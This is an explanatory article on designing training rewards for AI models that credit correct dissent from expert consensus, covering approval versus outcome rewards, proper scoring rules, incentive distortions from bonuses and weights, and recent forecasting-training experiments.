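# Reward designs that credit correct dissent against contemporary expert opinion

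## Correct dissent and why expert approval fails to reward it

Correct dissent is a true claim that the relevant experts reject when someone makes it. It poses a problem for training artificial intelligence because developers often train a model to increase its reward, a score given to each answer. Answers in mathematics and code can be checked automatically, but for questions without an automatic check, the score usually comes from people. Raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters are experts who are mistaken, the main model learns their mistake.

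Researchers have proposed several kinds of reward that might do better than expert approval at recognising correct dissent. Some score forecasts against events, or credit dissenters as expert opinion moves towards them. Others favour answers that turn out to be more common than people predict, have models debate before a judge, or give credit for pointing out observations that the accepted theory leaves unexplained. These rewards differ in how long the feedback takes to arrive and in how a model could game them.

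The consensus is the relevant experts' view, or their average probability, when someone makes a claim. Dissent is a stated claim or probability that differs from it. Vindication is later evidence or events showing that the dissenting claim was right. An approval reward depends on how highly present-day experts, or a model of them, rate an answer. An outcome reward depends on what happened or what investigators found, whatever experts thought beforehand.

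A dissenter can think a claim is more likely than the consensus does and still think it is probably false. Suppose the consensus gives a claim a 5% chance of being true and a dissenter gives it 30%. If they had to answer yes or no, both would say no. But if the dissenter's estimate is accurate, about 30 in 100 such claims are true, not the 5 the experts expected.

### What an approval reward pays for

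| | Experts approve | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | High reward (popular truth) | Low reward (unpopular truth) |
| Claim is false | High reward (popular falsehood) | Low reward (unpopular falsehood) |

The approval reward depends only on the column (whether experts agree with the claim), so it rewards popular falsehoods and penalizes unpopular truths. An outcome reward would depend on the row (whether the claim is true). The two rewards agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which contain most claims in a field where experts are mostly right. The table is a simplification, since a fair-minded expert may give decent marks to a well-argued answer that she thinks is wrong. This reduces the penalty for unpopular truths but doesn't remove it.

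The harm from this penalty depends on what the AI knows. While a model knows less than its raters, most of its disagreements with them are its own errors, so the penalty is usually deserved. Once it can know things they do not, it is right in a growing share of those disagreements. Suppose the model has good grounds for giving each of a hundred claims like the one above a 30% chance of being true, and thirty of them are true. Raters who believe 5% will mark the model down every time it says 30% and give it full marks every time it says 5%. Even a model that could identify exactly which thirty claims are true would be penalised for each one it named. Training then favours skill at predicting the raters over skill at predicting the world.

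Models can become very good at predicting what a field approves of. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small language models on records of which journals had published which research, then had them sort 120 unseen management-research pitches into four tiers of journal prestige. The best model placed 59.2% correctly, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members and 25% expected from guessing. Each pitch received only about three expert ratings, so the human figure is a fairly weak benchmark. Gong and colleagues treat journal tier as an institutional proxy, not as true quality. The experiment rewarded predicting approval and gave no credit for identifying true pitches that the journals would have rejected.

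### Right, justified, or just unpopular

A claim is right if it is true, justified if the evidence of its day supports it, and unpopular if most experts reject it. People often confuse these properties. A lucky guess can be right without any justification, and a justified inference from misleading data can be wrong. Whether a claim is unpopular depends only on what experts think of it.

*The Galileo Gambit 2017* (Respectful Insolence, 2017) describes how pseudoscientists often invoke Galileo, or Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, as if being rejected put their own theories in the same company. The blog post *They laughed at Galileo* (2008) argues that even if the establishment does sometimes ridicule a good idea, ridicule is no sign that an idea is good. However, Gradowski's *Fringe Theories* (2024) treats "fringe" as a label that leaves open whether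 a theory is true, and argues that intolerance of fringe theories has delayed important research. A reward that penalised all unpopular claims would repeat those delays, but rewarding claims for being unpopular would benefit pseudoscientists.

Continental drift is the standard case of an unpopular claim that was right. The German meteorologist and geophysicist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since moved apart. He cited matching coastlines, and rock strata and fossils that corresponded across oceans. Scientific American's *Science Improves When People Realize They Were Wrong* recounts that scientists discussed the idea widely in the 1920s and early 1930s, and that a majority rejected it, above all in the United States. Evidence from the ocean floor reopened the debate in the late 1950s. In the spring of 1966, Xavier Le Pichon,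 who had just defended a doctoral thesis against crustal movement, saw new magnetic data from the sea floor, went home and told his wife, "The conclusions of my thesis are wrong." Between 1967 and 1968 the revival grew into the theory of plate tectonics, some 55 years after Wegener's proposal and nearly four decades after his death.

Whether Wegener was justified is a harder question. He had no convincing account of what could drive continents through solid rock, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained that drift "explains nothing we wish to explain". Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) quotes the geologist Benjamin Jordan, who thinks it was unfair to demand a mechanism before taking the evidence seriously. Jordan has a point, but a geologist who thought drift improbable in 1930 was not foolish either, because the magnetic data that changed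 Le Pichon's mind did not yet exist. The strata and fossils could support a probability well above the consensus. A reasonable illustration is 30 per cent against 5, though nobody polled geologists at the time.

Cold fusion shows why a reward design should not credit boldness alone. On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Their apparatus was a palladium electrode in a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said its heat output was four times the electrical power supplied. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reported that two months later scores of research groups were ready to confirm or deny the claim, and more denied it than confirmed it. Groups at Texas A&M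 and Stanford were among those claiming to have detected neutrons or other particles, but MIT, Caltech and hundreds of other places failed to replicate the result.

In November 1989, a 20-member panel of the US Department of Energy declared the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive. Fusion on the claimed scale should release abundant neutrons, but the levels some laboratories had reported were too low by a factor of about a trillion. "That's not to say it's untrue," the panel's co-chairman, the physicist Norman Ramsey, said in Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*. At his urging, the panel added a preamble noting that even the strongest proponents admitted the experiments did not reproduce consistently, so nobody could yet call every claim proved or disproved. A second departmental review in 2004 found the claims no more convincing, as Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005)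 reported. Several institutions later re-tested the effect together to a high standard and found no evidence for it, as they reported in Nature in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019).

Physicists still find interesting results in work related to cold fusion, but none of them vindicates Pons and Fleischmann. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, covers an experiment suggesting that a deuterium nucleus's surroundings affect how it fuses. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving research programme with exotic atoms that will not solve the energy crisis. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, the science writer Philip Ball calls a Google-funded team that re-examined the subject "vindicated" in its bet that hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying. Any outcome reward needs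 a resolution, the act of settling a claim as true or false so that the reward can follow, and the resolution depends heavily on how the claim is worded. A careless judge could treat evidence that bears only on the physics of metal foils as support for the 1989 claim.

### How long, and how often

The feedback delay is the time between a claim and its resolution. Wegener's delay was unusually long, though other famous dissenters also waited years or decades.

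| Claim | Made | Broadly accepted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites come from space (Ernst Chladni) | 1794 | about 1804 | about 10 years |
| Handwashing by doctors prevents childbed fever (Ignaz Semmelweis) | 1847 | 1870s–1880s | about 30 years |
| A gigantic flood carved the scablands of Washington state (J Harlen Bretz) | 1923 | 1950s | about 30 years |
| The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most peptic ulcers (Barry Marshall and Robin Warren) | 1983 | 1994 | about 11 years |

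The end dates are approximate, since researchers rarely vote on such questions. *Helicobacter* had something close to a vote in 1994, when a panel of the US National Institutes of Health endorsed antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium.

A table like this makes dissenters look likely to be right, because it leaves out everyone who was wrong. It may also overstate the case for the people it includes. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the essayist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a widely shared list of ridiculed-but-vindicated scientists. Bretz passed, as did Hannes Alfvén, whose ideas about plasma in space astronomers ignored for thirty years. Chladni and the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar got half a point each, for a total of three points out of ten. The other six failed. For example, Robert Bakker, supposedly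 alone in thinking dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale, and the scientists who saw John Baird's early television seem to have been amazed, not scornful. By Alexander's rough estimate, recognition took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

Alexander started with people already famous for being right and asked how many had really faced rejection, so this result doesn't mean that dissent is right a third of the time. Estimating how often dissent is right would require a list of all the claims that experts rejected, including forgotten ones, and a count of how many were true. No such list exists, and neither *They laughed at Galileo* nor Quartz's *Scientific discoveries rejected before proven right* gives the total number of rejected claims. The first finds only one modern example that might count, Wegener. The second collects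 twenty cases but still says that rejected ideas turn out wrong far more often than right.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) examined 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices and found 396 reversals, meaning practices already in use that a trial found no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Reversals made up 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The other 1,373 tested novel practices, which could not be reversed because they were not yet established.

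Medical consensus is probably wrong less than a quarter of the time. Researchers tend to run expensive trials on practices that somebody already doubts, and the three prestigious journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as "established" if it was regularly used outside research, whether or not most specialists would have endorsed it. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the reversals, with the rest inconclusive or never reviewed. Calculating a success rate for dissenters would also require knowing how many doctors had doubted practices that later held up, which the count doesn't include.

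In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, the philosopher Peter Vickers claims, by contrast, that no scientific claim has ever been overturned once at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging, provided their community is large, international and diverse in perspective. The rejection of continental drift would not have met this standard, because many geologists in the southern hemisphere, mostly in South Africa, backed Wegener. Vickers's 95% is the share of scientists who assert a claim, while the 5% in the running example is the average probability experts assign to a claim, so the two figures are not complements. If a field's probabilities are well calibrated, one in twenty of the claims it rejects as 5% likely will be true, even though no one in the field has made a mistake.

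It can also be hard to know what the consensus is. Alexander admits in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* that without formal surveys he would have got expert opinion completely wrong in three of his own examples. He also worries that his case for consensus could become unfalsifiable, because any error that scientists later corrected can count as a success for science. The defensible conclusion is that dissent is seldom right against a near-unanimous and varied field, that it is right more often where the consensus is thin, and that nobody has a trustworthy percentage for either. A reward for disagreement alone would therefore mostly reward errors.

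### What experts prefer now

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what a model would learn from an approval reward. The researchers extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They then sent five of these hypotheses to each paper's authors, who rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. In total, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

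Scientists were more willing to pursue a hypothesis the more it resembled their own. They rated such hypotheses as less novel but more probable and feasible. Of the three ratings, probability had the most weight in the regression (0.31, against 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty). More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, though they did not rate them worse.

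A preference for probable hypotheses is no vice, and the liking for familiar ones may be partly sound, since the raters had just done the research in question and may have had good reason to think their own hypothesis correct. The trouble starts when someone turns these preferences into a reward. Bao and colleagues trained such a model, starting from the open language model Qwen3-14B, with a standard formula for learning from comparisons. Each hypothesis gets a score *r*, and the model's probability that a scientist rates A above B is

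P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the scientists' ratings, with an extra term for how far apart the two ratings were. The formula doesn't include whether A is true, so even the "probability" score measures only how probable scientists thought A was.

The model imitated the scientists' judgments moderately well. On unseen pairs of hypotheses, the biology version matched the scientists' ordering 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Existing reward models performed at about chance. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another 61% of the time, though this is a looser comparison because they were judging whole papers. Bao and colleagues warn that a model like theirs encodes current taste and will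 need recalibration as fields change. They did not test which hypotheses were true, so the study cannot show how often that taste is mistaken.

They did find that language models already avoid one kind of dissent, the null hypothesis, which in their sense predicts that an expected effect is absent. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, no model did. The evidence that approval rewards cause this is weak, because models not yet trained on human preferences did not consistently propose more nulls. The habit may come from the scientific literature, where findings of no effect are seldom published.

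## Scoring rules that pay for being right when the consensus is wrong

An outcome reward has to depend on the probabilities themselves. If it scored only yes-or-no answers, the dissenter at 30% and the experts at 5% would get the same score, because both would count as "no".

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and a result into a number. The obvious rule scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened, so an 80% forecast of a claim that proves true earns 0.8. *Scores FAQ*, a guide from the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses a fair die to show that this rule rewards misreporting. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% averages 0.72 by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%. The rule therefore removes the incentive to report moderate dissent. If a dissenter believes a claim has a 30% chance of being true, when the consensus is lower,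 and reports *p*, her expected score is 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is highest when *p* is zero, so she does best by dropping her disagreement and going below the consensus.

A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they report what they truly believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that McCarthy described the general form of such rules in 1956, and that researchers applied them in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

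### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts, and the logarithmic score, which dates back at least to 1952. For a claim given probability *p*, with *o* = 1 if it is true and *o* = 0 if it is false:

Brier score = −(*o* − *p*)²

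Logarithmic score = ln *p* if the claim is true, ln(1 − *p*) if it is false

A perfect forecast scores zero under either rule and any other forecast scores less. (Many writers drop the minus sign from the Brier score and treat lower as better. Gneiting and Raftery also add the squared error on "false" to the squared error on "true", which doubles the number and changes no incentive.)

To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*. Her expected score is

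−*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects how uncertain the claim is and does not depend on her report. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise. So she does best by reporting honestly, and the expected loss from a misreport is the square of its distance from her belief.

With the logarithmic score she expects *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this expression as *p* changes is (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is positive while *p* is below *q* and negative once *p* is above it, so the peak is at *p* = *q*. The expected cost of a misreport is

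*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

a standard measure of how far apart two forecasts are, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Subtracting the consensus's score

Raw scores make a poor reward for dissent, because they mix the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the claim. Someone who says 30% about a claim whose true chance is 30% expects a Brier score of −0.21, while someone who says 1% about a claim whose true chance is 1% expects about −0.01. Neither forecast could be better. Rewarding average scores also encourages forecasters to skip uncertain claims, where dissent is most useful. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants a good average Brier score should skip any question so uncertain that she expects to score below her average on it, even if she knows the exact probability.

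The remedy is to compare her with the experts on the same claim. A score against the consensus is her score minus the score that the consensus forecast *c* would have earned:

score against the consensus = *S*(*p*, *o*) − *S*(*c*, *o*)

Her report *p* appears only in the first term and she cannot change the second, so reporting her true belief still maximises her expected score after the subtraction. If that belief is accurate, her expected gain equals the divergence between her forecast and the consensus, which is (*q* − *c*)² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the logarithmic score. If she copies the consensus, she scores zero.

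Metaculus uses a similar rule, the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Subtracting an average of scores can reward copying the consensus. Suppose half the experts say 1% and half say 9%, so the average is 5%. On the Brier score, someone who copies that average beats the experts' average score by 0.0016 whether the claim is true or false, because averaging cancels some of the scatter in their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who know nothing about a question can therefore gain points by repeating the crowd's view. Subtracting the score of the consensus forecast instead removes that advantage.

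Dividing by the consensus's score is much worse than subtracting it. Meteorologists often report a "skill score", the share of a reference forecast's error that a new forecast eliminates, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper. Suppose the organiser applies one claim by claim in the running example. The consensus of 5% has a squared error of 0.9025 if the claim is true and 0.0025 if it is false, so dividing by that error makes the same error count 361 times as much if the claim is false. A dissenter who believes 30% would then do best to report about 0.1%. The distortion fades if the organiser averages over many claims before dividing, but subtraction never causes it.

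All this assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the consensus. Sempere and Lawsen describe how she might do so by opening puppet accounts that make bad forecasts and drag the average down. More subtly, she has a reason to keep her evidence to herself. If she believes 30% and her arguments move the experts from 5% to 20% before the organiser records their view, her expected logarithmic gain falls from 0.32 to 0.03. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time for this sort of reason, especially in tournaments with prize money. This would be bad for science, since a dissenter's reasons are often more valuable than her number. Recording the consensus when she files her claim removes most of the problem, because persuading people afterwards does not reduce her gain.

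### What 30% earns against 5%

If the claim proves true, the dissenter's logarithmic score beats the experts' by ln(0.30/0.05) = ln 6 = 1.79, because she gave it six times the probability they did. If it proves false, her score falls short of theirs by ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31, because she gave 70% to the right answer and they gave 95%.

| | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Claim proves true | +1.79 | +0.4125 |
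| Claim proves false | −0.31 | −0.0875 |
| Share of such claims that must be true to break even | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Expected gain if the true chance is 30% | +0.32 | +0.0625 |
| Expected gain if the true chance is 5% | −0.20 | −0.0625 |

The dissenter scores worse than the experts on most of her claims but better overall. Across a hundred claims like this one, of which thirty are true, she gains about 54 points on the true ones and loses about 21 on the others. Even if only one in six of her 30% claims came true, which would make her badly overconfident, she would still get a better logarithmic score than experts who had said 5%.

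The scoring rule rewards a dissenter for being right and penalizes her for being wrong, and the penalty grows with her confidence. Someone who in April 1989 gave a 30% chance, against a consensus of 5%, that independent laboratories would confirm Pons and Fleischmann's excess heat would have lost 0.31 points. Someone who gave a 90% chance would have lost 2.25.

These payments have a neat interpretation as bets. Gneiting and Raftery set out a result by Mark Schervish, under which almost any proper score for a yes-or-no claim amounts to a bundle of small bets at different prices. A bet at price *t* wins 1 − *t* if the claim is true and loses *t* if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the chance of truth is above *t*. By moving from 5% to 30%, the dissenter takes all the bets priced between those two numbers. Someone who believes 30% expects to profit on each of them. If she went on to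 51%, she would also take the bets priced from 30% to 51%, and she expects to lose on those. (The economist Robin Hanson's betting markets turn the same idea into actual trades.)

Proper scores differ in how their bets are distributed across prices. The Brier score's bets are spread evenly. The logarithmic score's bets have a density proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) at price *t*, so they are about 25 times as dense at 1% as at 50%. The choice of score matters a great deal for dissent from a very confident consensus. Suppose the experts give a claim a probability of 0.1% and a dissenter correctly gives it 10%. Her expected logarithmic gain is 0.37, slightly more than in the running example, but her expected Brier gain is 0.0098, less than a sixth of the Brier gain in that example. A designer who cares most about claims that experts dismiss almost entirely should therefore prefer the logarithmic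 score.

That choice makes scores volatile. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. This caps the Peer score at 691, which a forecaster would get by giving 99.9% to an event that happens when everyone else had given it 0.1%. Such limits also make the rule no longer exactly proper for someone whose belief lies outside them.

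A consensus can also be very hard to beat. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models search tools and had them forecast 230 events from March to May 2026. One of their measures, "Information Alpha", is a logarithmic score against the consensus of a crowd of forecasters rather than experts. Every model scored below zero. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −0.36, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 70% of the probability that the crowd gave it. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and crowds that forecast news events may be better calibrated than scientists judging a new theory. Still, a model that disagreed with that crowd as often as these did would have lost by doing so, and its developers would have learned this from a reward of this type.

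### What a bonus for dissent does

Since a proper score already rewards correct dissent, an extra prize for it is unnecessary, and it is also harmful because it can reward exaggeration. Suppose an organiser adds a bonus *B* to the Brier score for anyone who puts a rejected claim above 50% and turns out to be right. A forecaster who believes 30% can qualify by reporting 51%. This worsens her expected Brier score by (0.51 − 0.30)² = 0.0441, but her 30% chance of the bonus adds 0.3*B*. She therefore gains by exaggerating once *B* exceeds 0.147, about a third of the 0.4125 advantage that an honest 30% forecast already has over a 5% consensus when the claim is true.

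Larger bonuses give people with weaker beliefs a reason to exaggerate. With a bonus of 0.5, anyone who thinks a claim has more than about a 20% chance of being true does best by reporting at least 51%. With a bonus of 1, the threshold falls to about 14%. Readers of the forecasts then can't distinguish dissenters who think the claim is as likely as not from those who think it is unlikely. Contests that pay only the top scorer also encourage exaggeration.

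The organiser could make the bonus safe by attaching an equal penalty, so that anyone who reports above 50% gains *B* if the claim is true and loses *B* if it is false. This adds one more bet to the bundle, at even odds. The forecaster who believes 30% would expect to lose 0.4*B* on it and would decline it.

Multiplying scores can do as much damage as adding to them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that a proper score becomes improper if the organiser multiplies it by a weight that depends on the result. The forecaster's best report is then her belief, reweighted in the same way:

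best report = *w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)),

where *w*₁ is the weight if the claim is true and *w*₀ the weight if it is false. Doubling all scores on claims that end in vindication sounds like a reasonable way to honour dissent, but it moves the best report for someone who believes 30% to 46%.

In the extreme case, the organiser scores only the claims that came true, and the best report is always 100%. Lerch and colleagues simulated a similar case with two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other, an "extremist", added a large constant to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But when they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). They compare this with the praise economists received after 2008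 for having predicted the financial crisis. Training a model on a list of famous vindicated scientists would also be a mistake, because the list was selected by outcome.

A scoring rule can also include such weights by accident. Sempere and Lawsen found this in the rule used by several forecasting platforms, including Good Judgment Open, which averaged each forecaster's daily score over the days a question stayed open. For example, a question might have a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise stay open for a year and resolve "no". The forecast from the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the answer is "yes", but only 2/52 of it if the answer is "no". A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore maximizes their expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. Metaculus avoids this by counting the remaining days as zeros when a question resolves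 early, so that each day has the same weight whatever the outcome. The problem is relevant to scientific claims because a striking effect can often be confirmed at once, whereas its absence may take years to establish.

An organiser can set the stakes for each claim in advance without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Prediction scores*, part of the documentation for the statistics package inlabru, notes that a proper score stays proper when it is multiplied by a fixed positive number or has a constant added to it. To encourage forecasters to put more effort into questioning the consensus, an organiser could double the stakes on every claim that experts put below 10%, provided that losses double as well as gains. The stakes must not depend on the forecaster's own report. If they doubled only for forecasts at least 20 points from a consensus of 5%, someone who believed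 20% would report 25%, because her expected Brier gain over the consensus would rise from 0.0225 to 0.04.

### When the experts vote on the result

So far there has been a fact that settles each claim. In many fields the experts disagree about what an experiment showed, and outsiders have nobody else to ask. Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm*, designed a rule for such fields that needs no outside referee. The reward for an expert on one question is

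*r* = (*s*_big − *s*) × Δ*s* × |*V*|.

Here *s* is the expert's surprisal, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so a lower number means a better forecast. Δ*s* is the standard deviation of all the experts' surprisals, and *s*_big is the mean surprisal plus Δ*s*. The first factor therefore rewards accuracy relative to colleagues. The factor Δ*s* is meant to stop experts from collecting points on trivial questions, since it is zero if everyone makes the same forecast. Each expert also votes +1 if she thinks the result was "yes" and −1 if she thinks it was "no", and *V* is the average vote. The sign of *V* determines which result counts as the outcome, and the reward shrinks when the experts are divided because *V* is then close to zero.

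The rule has the attractive aim of making rivals agree beforehand on questions that would separate their theories, but its weight Δ*s* depends on the result. Suppose nineteen experts on a panel of twenty say 5%, one says 30%, and everybody later agrees on the result. If the claim is true, Δ*s* is 0.39 and the dissenter earns 0.82. If it is false, Δ*s* is 0.07 and she loses 0.015. She breaks even if 1.8% of such claims are true, which is less than the consensus of 5%, so she would gain from this dissent even if the other experts were exactly right. She would also gain from exaggerating. If she believes 30%, her expected reward is 0.23 for reporting 30% and 0.39 for reporting 64%, which is roughly her best option. Calculating the spread from the other experts' probabilities before the result is known would remove most of this distortion. Ye and colleagues describe a related fault in a common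 training algorithm for language models, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group.

Gonzalez-Hernandez and colleagues simulated a group of twenty experts to see whether a group that starts out wrong would come to believe a true theory. Each expert had a degree of belief in the theory, from strong disbelief to strong belief, and stronger believers made better forecasts. The experts always forecast according to their beliefs, so the simulation did not test for exaggeration. After each question, experts with low rewards tended to shift towards the view of the top scorer. Experts could also reject a result that surprised them, and a parameter *b*, the bias, set how often they did.

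In the most relevant runs, nineteen experts began in strong disbelief and one in strong belief. When the experts cared enough about rewards and the bias *b* was below about 0.4, the group reliably began to move towards the truth by around the hundredth question. When *b* was above about 0.85, it was unlikely ever to do so. The vote probably explains the difference. When most of the group is wrong, a typical expert accepts an unwelcome result with a probability of roughly *e*^−*b*, which is 67% when *b* is 0.4 and 43% when it is 0.85. Once fewer than half accept the result, the majority records the wrong outcome, and the lone believer's accurate forecasts count as errors.

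Even a group that began in unanimous disbelief could come to accept the true theory if *b* was below about 0.6, but only because the simulation gave each expert a small chance of changing her mind at random. The simulations are an encouraging proof of principle for fields with mild bias and many questions. They are weaker evidence about real experts, because the model assumes that believing the true theory improves forecasts on every question, and that experts notice who is scoring best and adopt their views.

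Alfred Wegener faced strong opposition and had few questions on which to be scored. In a hypothetical panel of twenty geologists voting in the 1920s on whether the continents had moved, nineteen give the claim a 5% probability and vote "no", while Wegener gives it 90% and votes "yes". *V* is −0.9, so the recorded outcome is "no". Wegener loses 0.73 and each of the others gains 0.27. He would have lost less if he had been less sure of the claim, even though it was true. If the panel had split evenly, *V* would have been zero and nobody would have received anything. He could have been rewarded on this question only once most of the panel agreed with him, which for geology as a whole happened long after his death. Until then, the scheme would have looked like an outcome reward but worked as an approval reward.

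The rule is meant for narrower questions than that. A geologist who thought drift absurd could still have agreed that a particular fossil had turned up on both sides of an ocean, and Wegener might have earned points for predicting it. But agreement about fossils would not have won over critics such as Jeffreys, and the sea-floor data that might have done so came decades later. There was also too little time for the hundred or so questions that the simulated experts needed. Wegener lived for 18 years after proposing drift, so his field would have had to settle more than five of them a year. The result would also have depended on who sat on the panel, since many South African geologists accepted drift while most American ones rejected it.

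## Training models on events whose outcomes are known

When an event has a public outcome, such as who won an election or whether a company released a product by Friday, nobody needs to vote on the right answer. Forecasts can be scored against what happened, whatever anyone expected. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on such events, using the Brier or logarithmic score as the reward. Their experiments are the best available test of whether a proper scoring rule can teach a model to disagree correctly with a consensus.

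### One round of training

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, separate the predictor, which is the model in training, from the resolver, a second model that looks up what happened. One round has five steps:

1. The developers choose a question, such as whether a company will launch a phone by 19 February, and a cutoff date before the answer was known. They hide every news article published after the cutoff.
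2. The predictor reads the question and the remaining articles, reasons in writing and states a probability. It makes several attempts (often four), and because chance plays a part in how a language model writes, the probabilities differ.
3. The resolver, which can read the later articles, records whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts.
4. A proper scoring rule turns each probability and the outcome into a reward.
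5. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then adjusts the predictor to make the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

Developers can train a predictor on last year's events instead of waiting for future ones. But the events must have happened after the predictor's original training data ends, or it may reproduce memorized outcomes instead of predicting them.

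Suppose the predictor makes two attempts at a claim that experts consider 5% likely, answering 5% in one and 30% in the other. The 30% attempt's Brier score is better than the average of the two by 0.206 if the claim is true and worse by 0.044 if it is false. If 30% of such claims are true, the 30% attempt gains 0.031 on average, so training gradually moves the predictor towards dissent.

Scoring against the consensus would not affect training here, because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount and the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Comparing the trained model with the consensus is still essential for finding out whether the model has learned anything the experts didn't know.

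### Four experiments

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. The forecasting model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have trained on later events. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecasts of seven runs had an average squared error of 0.190. The model's error before this training was 0.215, and that of o1, a much larger OpenAI model, was 0.202. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate than any of these, with an error of 0.151.

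*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions generated from news, with the logarithmic score as the reward, and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Training reduced the model's squared error from 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to everything, to 0.179. A model seven times its size scored 0.211. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened also fell by half, so a good part of the improvement was in calibration. The study compared the model only with other language models, not with the Metaculus crowd, so it offers no evidence about dissent.

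*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models about events that had not happened yet, so nothing had to be hidden from them. Each day the system collected around 2,000 questions from 72 websites and kept 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be 84–85°F. At 20:00, three small models searched the web and gave their probabilities, and the system stored their work. At 20:30 the next evening, it looked up the outcomes, discarded the questions whose outcomes were not available (about 36%), filled in the rewards for the rest and updated the models. After eight days of training, the models were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions, with improvements in most subject areas.

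AlphaBet, the method that Ye and colleagues developed, gets more training out of each event by asking about it on several dates. They took 1,028 Polymarket events and had the model GLM-4.5-Air forecast them on a total of 3,965 event-dates. On each date the model could search an archive of the news up to that day, read articles and run calculations. Every forecast then received its own score against the single eventual outcome. On 230 later events, the model's error fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These figures add up the squared errors over all the possible answers, so they are larger than those in the other studies. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.)

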